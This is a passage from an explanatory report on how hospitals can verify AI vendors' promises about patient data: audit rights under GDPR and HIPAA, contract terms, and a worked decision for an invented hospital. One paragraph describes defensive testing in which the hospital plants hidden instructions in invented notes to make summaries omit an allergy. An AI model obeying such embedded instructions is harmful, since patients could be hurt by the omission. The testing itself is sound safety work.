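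Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers on their own "can't change companies' behavior," and that companies should be required to fix the problems testers find. In Illinois, the auditor must recommend improvements, but the developer can ignore any recommendation that goes beyond its legal duties.

### European and American rules on patients' data

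The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives business customers an audit right that American law doesn't. A hospital that decides why and how to use patients' data is a "controller", and an AI vendor that handles the data for it is a "processor". Under Article 28, their contract has to include the following duties for the vendor:

- It uses the data only on the hospital's documented instructions.
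- It gets the hospital's authorisation before using subcontractors, and binds them to the same data-protection duties.
- It deletes or returns the data when the service ends, as the hospital chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy.
- It gives the hospital the information needed to show compliance, and allows audits and inspections by the hospital or an auditor the hospital appoints.

The hospital receives the results. If a vendor breaches Article 28, regulators can fine it up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the vendor trained its own models on the notes without the hospital's instructions, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis, and the maximum fine for lacking one is twice as high.

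A vendor's standard contract usually lets the vendor answer an audit request with a SOC 2 report and allows an inspection only if the report isn't enough. A hospital should make sure the contract entitles it to more when the report doesn't test the promise in question. A doctor with a personal account has no Article 28 right to send an auditor, because the developer is normally the controller of that account's data. The doctor can still ask to see or erase personal data.

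HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement before a vendor handles identifiable patient information on the hospital's behalf. The agreement limits what the vendor may do with the information, binds subcontractors to the same restrictions, and requires the vendor to report breaches. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the information if feasible.

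HIPAA also requires the vendor to open its relevant books and records to the federal health department, but the hospital gets an audit right only if it negotiates one. The department can fine vendors directly, up to roughly $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same rule. State attorneys general can also sue, but patients can't sue under HIPAA itself.

The agreement should also cover de-identified data. If it allows the vendor to remove patients' identities, HIPAA no longer protects the remaining data, and the vendor could train on it without breaking that law. A hospital that objects needs an agreement that forbids the vendor from de-identifying data for its own purposes. If a doctor pastes a patient's note into a personal account with no agreement in place, the hospital is likely to face consequences for the violation before the developer does.

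### Suing over deceptive statements

Consumer-protection laws apply to almost any company that makes a false claim to the public about data or safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted over broken promises to delete data. It accused the photo app Ever of keeping photos from closed accounts after telling users it would delete them. In 2021 the company settled and had to destroy those photos and the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings and undermined parents' deletion requests.

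A court order to destroy a model could cost an AI developer far more than a fine. But courts might not issue one for a large model that had learned only a little from one hospital's notes, because it would do so much harm to the model's other users.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. No court has ruled on the allegations. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that the states' legal theory concerns what the company said about the product, not whether the product is dangerous. The states would therefore need evidence of what OpenAI said and of what was true, and the evidence of what was true is mostly inside the company. Unlike an ordinary customer, an attorney general can demand internal documents before filing a suit.

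Specific statements are easier to enforce than vague ones. A court may dismiss "state-of-the-art" as sales talk that no reasonable buyer would take literally, but it can determine whether a developer kept a promise to delete chats within 30 days. A hospital that gets a developer to put a precise claim in writing can more easily check the claim and take it to court.

### What to put in the contract

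A zero-retention term should define what the developer may not keep. If it covers only "prompts and outputs", the developer might still keep summaries, classifier scores or cached numerical versions of a note. The term should also name the services and models, cover cloud hosts, and list every exception, including flagged content. The hospital should also require prompt notice of legal holds where the law allows it, since a court order once required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

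Unless the contract prevents it, the developer may change the terms later, as Anthropic did with its 30-day retention rule. A better contract would require, say, 90 days' written notice of any change to how the developer handles data, so that the hospital has time to find another supplier. It would also keep the old terms for models already in use and let the hospital leave without a penalty. The developer should give the same notice of new subcontractors, and the hospital should be able to object before they receive any data. Objecting afterwards would be nearly useless, because the subcontractor might already have copied the notes.

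A contract that grants a right to audit should specify who may audit, how often, who pays, and which systems the auditor can see. Developers reasonably resist letting hundreds of customers inspect their data centres. One compromise is for several customers to appoint a single auditor each year, with an extra inspection after a breach or if a canary resurfaces. The contract should also permit the hospital to plant canaries.

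The deadline for reporting a breach should be short. HIPAA allows a vendor up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the hospital. The GDPR requires the vendor to tell the hospital "without undue delay" and then generally gives the hospital 72 hours to notify the regulator. A contract can set a limit of 24 or 48 hours from when the vendor first suspects a breach, so that the vendor can't delay by prolonging its investigation.

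Proof of deletion is often a certificate in which the vendor states that it has deleted the data. That is still a promise, but the hospital can make it more useful by requiring a named officer to sign it, list the systems, backups and subcontractors it covers, and attach the deletion logs. An officer who has to sign is more likely to ask the engineers whether the statement is true. Encryption offers stronger protection if the vendor stores the notes only in encrypted form and the hospital controls the key, because destroying the key makes every stored copy unreadable. But the vendor still has to decrypt the notes to run the model, and it could make a readable copy then.

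Most vendors cap what they will pay if they break the contract, often at the previous 12 months' fees. Suppose a hospital pays $300,000 a year, and a breach exposes 100,000 patients, costing $10 each for letters, phone lines and legal advice. The hospital would lose $1 million and recover at most $300,000. Customers with enough bargaining power negotiate a higher cap, or no cap, for breaches of confidentiality. That term also needs to cover unauthorised training, which a vendor might argue is not a breach of security.

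### Why a court can't replace detection

Court awards, like damage to reputation, are a weaker deterrent when failures are unlikely to be discovered. Suppose a developer would have to spend $200,000 a year to make sure that one large customer's deleted notes also disappear from every backup, and the customer would win $2 million if it could prove a failure. With a 2 percent chance of discovery each year, the expected annual cost of neglecting the backups is only $40,000, and the award would have to exceed $10 million to make neglect unprofitable. An annual inspection that caught half of all such failures would raise the expected cost to $1 million with the same award.

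But detection doesn't help much if the penalty is too small. With a liability cap of $300,000, even a 50 percent chance of discovery gives the developer an expected cost of $150,000, still less than the cost of deleting the notes properly. The hospital needs both an audit right and a cap high enough to make proper deletion cheaper than the expected penalty. These figures leave out damage to the developer's reputation and claims by other customers, which would add a lot if the failure became public.

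The hospital would also have to prove its case. American courts let the parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents, but they usually dismiss a suit based only on suspicion before that stage. A hospital that only suspects its notes are still in a backup may therefore never obtain the logs that would show whether they are. A contract can partly fix this by making it a breach in itself to lose the deletion logs or refuse an inspection, because the hospital can prove either one without access to the developer's systems.

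Employees sometimes provide the missing evidence. The Illinois law forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it protects only those responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that the deletion program had stopped working would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

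## A worked decision for a hospital's patient records

Even a hospital with a good contract has to decide whether to send its patients' notes at all. Eastmoor, an invented American hospital, wants software to summarise each patient's notes before a consultation. Its doctors already like a chatbot made by Tessel, an invented developer with a good reputation and terms similar to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The summaries would save a lot of time, but Tessel would receive diagnoses, drug histories and family secrets for thousands of people.

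Eastmoor first has to establish which product it is buying, because its business associate agreement may cover one way of using a model and not another. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, the agreement covers chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan. Staff may also be able to use the newest models through Claude Code, but the agreement covers that use only if the hospital has applied an extra configuration. It never covers Claude bought through another company's cloud.

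OpenAI's documents are harder to reconcile. The *Healthcare Addendum* rules out patient data on any endpoint that isn't eligible for zero retention, but *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* allows patient data on the endpoint for uploaded files, which isn't eligible. The documents may date from different times, so a hospital has to go by the version it signed.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

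Eastmoor writes down the five claims it needs and asks Tessel for evidence on each.

| Claim | Evidence Tessel offers | What the evidence covers | What Eastmoor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessel doesn't train on our notes | A contract term, and a SOC 2 report that tests who can copy the business logs | Known routes out of those logs, January to June | That Tessel named every route, and that its subcontractors don't train on their copies |
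| Tessel deletes our notes within 30 days | Published retention rules, and an auditor's check of 25 deletions | The main storage system | That backups and flagged notes follow the rules too |
| Tessel's staff don't routinely read our notes | Rules for reviewers, and a log of each time one opens a note | Access through the official review system | That engineers have no other way in |
| The model we chose writes the summaries | The model's name on each answer, and a comparison of two routes to it | Swaps by a reseller | That Tessel itself runs the model it names |
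| Safeguards stay on | Tessel's safety report, and an outside evaluator's tests | One version of the model, before its release | That the same safeguards run on Eastmoor's traffic |

Eastmoor could accidentally make the deletion claim untrue for its own data, because one OpenAI endpoint stores whole conversations until the customer deletes them. A hospital programmer who chose that endpoint could build up a permanent archive at OpenAI without noticing. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) covers similar tools, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. It tells hospitals to give the supplier clear instructions on storage, and to have other copies deleted once the final text is in the patient's record.

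For staff access, Eastmoor can borrow from Anthropic's terms for its newest models. Anthropic says none of its staff can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Eligible customers can also get access logs and manage the encryption keys. Eastmoor should insist on seeing the logs, because a log that only Tessel reads would give Eastmoor little reassurance.

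The named model may not write every answer, even if nobody is cheating. According to Lushbinary, a company blog, Anthropic sends some flagged requests about biology and chemistry from Fable 5 to an older model. A patient's note about a poisoning or a rare infection might also be sent to the older model.

Eastmoor can partly check the last two claims itself. It writes 300 invented notes with known doses and allergies, and hides instructions to leave out an allergy in some of them. If the summaries contain no serious errors, Eastmoor can be 95 percent confident that the serious error rate on similar notes is below about 1 percent. The test provides little evidence about Tessel's filters against weapons or hacking, but a patient is more likely to be hurt by a summary that omits an allergy.

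Official lists and famous customers provide less assurance than they seem to. NHS England keeps a registry of companies that sell scribing tools, but the companies certify themselves. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England says that it checks only whether entries are complete and doesn't endorse any supplier. Digital Health Insights names Cedars-Sinai, Boston Children's Hospital and several other American health systems that have adopted OpenAI's ChatGPT product for healthcare. Their lawyers presumably read the contract carefully, but they are no more able than Eastmoor to see whether OpenAI deletes a chat.

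### How a clean audit should change the hospital's mind

Suppose Eastmoor thinks there is a 5 percent chance the no-training claim is false. Tessel's good reputation is a reason not to set the estimate higher, but reputation is a weak deterrent when a breach is unlikely to be discovered. Suppose also that an audit catches 60 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

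Out of 10,000 such claims, 500 would be false and 9,500 true. The auditor would flag 300 of the false ones and 475 of the true ones, leaving 200 false and 9,025 true claims with clean reports. In general,

chance the claim is false after a clean report = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the chance before the audit, c is the share of false claims the audit catches, and f is the share of true claims it wrongly flags. Here the result is 200 / 9,225, or about 2.2 percent. A clean audit therefore removes a little over half of the doubt.

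If the auditor flags the claim, the chance that it is false rises to 300 / 775, or about 39 percent. The claim is still more likely to be true than false, so Eastmoor should ask what the auditor found before accusing Tessel.

If a report doesn't cover the claim, the chance that Tessel is training on the notes stays at 5 percent, because the report would be just as clean if Tessel were training on every note. This is the usual danger with a SOC 2 report. Selective reporting also weakens the evidence. If Tessel hired two auditors with independent chances of error and showed customers only a clean report, that report would lower the chance only to 3.3 percent.

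Relying on five claims is also riskier than relying on one. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be 23 percent. Clean audits would cut this to about 10 percent if they covered all five claims, but only to 18 percent if they covered two. In practice the claims aren't independent, because a company that is careless about deletion is probably careless about access too.

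To compare the value of different precautions, Eastmoor needs to estimate the loss from a false no-training claim. Suppose the hospital and its patients would lose $5 million, and giving up the service would cost $400,000 in doctors' time. Suppose also that technical proof would lower the chance of a false claim to 0.5 percent, and sending less data would lower the loss to $1 million.

| Precaution | Chance the claim is false | Loss if it is false | Expected cost |
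|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $5 million | $250,000 |
| A report whose scope misses the claim | 5% | $5 million | $250,000 |
| An audit of the claim | 2.2% if clean | $5 million | $131,000 |
| Technical proof | 0.5% | $5 million | $25,000 |
| Sending less data | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |

The figure for the audit assumes that Eastmoor gives up the service if the auditor flags the claim. It adds $100,000 for false claims the audit misses and $31,000 for the 7.75 percent chance that Eastmoor has to give up the service. The audit is therefore worth up to $119,000 to Eastmoor. One hospital might not pay that much to check one claim, but an audit can cover several claims and several hospitals can share the bill.

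These results depend mostly on the starting chance and the size of the loss. If Eastmoor had started at 1 percent, the audit would be worth less than $8,000. Nobody knows the true starting chance, and a manager who likes Tessel could easily convince themselves that it is 1 percent. The catch rate matters too, since catching 30 percent of false claims instead of 60 would reduce the audit's value to $50,000. The false alarm rate matters much less, because doubling it would cost Eastmoor only $19,000.

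Once Eastmoor has cut the possible loss to $1 million, the audit would be worth nothing to it unless the findings led Tessel to fix something. Even if the auditor flagged the claim, the expected loss would be about $387,000, slightly less than the cost of giving up the service, so Eastmoor would keep using the service whatever the auditor found.

### Removing identifiers

Sending less data did well in this comparison partly because it works even if Tessel is lying. Eastmoor could send only the notes relevant to the appointment and replace names and record numbers with codes, which its own computers would convert back afterwards.

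The software that finds the names can miss many of them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a case in which a trained model found 39 percent of the names in a set of nursing notes, while tools based on dictionaries found 97 percent. If a tool finds 97 percent of names and its misses are independent, about a quarter of notes with ten names would still contain at least one. Eastmoor would have to test the tool on its own notes before relying on it.

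Removing every name may not be enough to hide a patient's identity. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) points out that in childhood cancer, the name of a specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a patient. Removing those details as well would make the summary much less useful. Eastmoor should probably keep such patients' notes out of the service.

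### A private cloud service with remote attestation

Tessel doesn't offer attestation, so Eastmoor would have to rent protected servers from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on them. Eastmoor's software would check the attestation before sending each note. This would give Eastmoor good evidence for the first four claims on its list, though the 0.5 percent in the table may be too optimistic if the cloud company is dishonest.

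A closed service can offer part of this protection. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a hospital can hold the stored copy under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic sends safety alerts to the hospital's staff. But Anthropic's machines would still process the readable note.

Some public bodies may have to go further. In November 2025 Privatim, the conference of Swiss data protection officers, adopted a resolution that restricts public bodies' use of international cloud software for sensitive data, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site. The main condition is that the public body encrypts the data itself and keeps the key from the provider. An ordinary closed model can't summarise a note that stays encrypted. heise online's *Switzerland* calls the resolution a de facto ban, though the legal site datenrecht.ch notes that it doesn't expressly prohibit using the cloud.

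### An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines

The university hospital Saint-Luc in Brussels chose to run a model itself. It installed the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on a $400,000 server and connected it to patients' records (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). No patient data leaves the hospital's network. In the first five months after the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 staff used the model for 14,910 conversations.

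This means the hospital doesn't have to rely on the vendor's claims about training, deletion and staff access, and it knows which model is running. But Saint-Luc took on a lot of work. It notified the Belgian medicines agency that the system was an in-house medical device. Before each update, it runs standard tests, then has selected doctors try the new model on real cases. It also has to secure the server, where a break-in could expose patients as badly as one at Tessel.

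No vendor monitors the model's safety either. Saint-Luc's doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers during a one-month pilot, and 22 of those ratings were negative. Ratings became rarer after the wider launch, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the summaries are accurate. Griot and colleagues measured how much people used the system, not whether patients did better.

A cheaper server may not be good enough. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six small open models at Lausanne University Hospital, which could not send patient data to outside services. All six summarised discharge letters poorly and scored at most 0.34 out of 1 at finding identifiers, compared with 0.94 for a specialised tool. These models are now old, and ICT&health's *On-premise medical AI nears cloud model performance* (2026) reports on a hospital-based system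 that came close to a cloud model at diagnosis. Eastmoor would have to test any model it was considering on its 300 invented notes.

University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany took a middle course, running a larger model on a server with one H100 chip. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 percent of 91 users surveyed were moderately or extremely satisfied with the quality of the model's answers. Twelve users complained of false answers, such as invented references.

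### Eastmoor's decision

Eastmoor doesn't have the staff to run its own model safely, so it signs a one-year contract with Tessel for a configuration that the business associate agreement covers. It sends only the relevant notes, with names and record numbers replaced, and excludes psychiatric records and records of rare childhood diseases. The contract gives Eastmoor a shared right to audit and notice of any change in terms. Eastmoor turns off feedback buttons and optional features. It also tests an open-weight model on invented notes, so that it has an alternative if Tessel's terms get worse.

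A hospital with Saint-Luc's budget and engineers should probably run its own model. A hospital that couldn't reliably remove identifiers should insist on attestation or a thorough audit, because it could still lose $5 million.

Refusing every tool also carries a risk, because doctors may turn to ones the hospital hasn't approved. Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked the medical AI service OpenEvidence after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. Monument's chief information officer then faced objections, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). Eastmoor's doctors are more likely to respect a ban on other tools if the approved one works well.

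### When to check again

Eastmoor's evidence describes particular products and dates, so some events should send it back to the relevant claims before the contract comes up for renewal:

- Tessel releases or withdraws a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after releasing it with new retention terms, then restored access on July 1, 2026, according to Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*. A hospital using it would have needed to check both the replacement and the model that came back.
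- Tessel adds a feature. OpenAI warns that features missing from its list aren't automatically covered by its healthcare agreement. An improved memory that draws on past chats is outside the agreement, although an administrator can switch it on.
- Tessel changes its terms, its owner or a subcontractor, or receives a court order to keep data. OpenAI promises written notice before it withdraws zero retention for a model, but someone at the hospital has to read that notice.
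- An audit finds an exception, or the next report is late.
- A canary resurfaces, or the error rate on the invented notes jumps.
- Doctors start using the tool differently. If they ask it to suggest treatments, Eastmoor should repeat its safety tests and check whether the tool now counts as a medical device. NHS England advises hospitals to review changes in function for this reason, and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

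Eastmoor should also look for staff who use personal accounts, since no change at Tessel would alert it to that.

Most of this checking would be a waste of time for the hospital's recruitment office, which wants to use Tessel's chatbot to improve the wording of job advertisements. The text contains no patient data and will soon be public, so the hospital would lose almost nothing if Tessel trained on it or kept it for years. Even a 5 percent chance of losing $500 because of a false claim would be an expected loss of only $25, less than the cost of an hour spent reading an audit report. A person will read each advertisement before it goes out and can correct mistakes. Tessel's reputation and standard terms are enough here, as long as the office doesn't enter applicants' medical forms.
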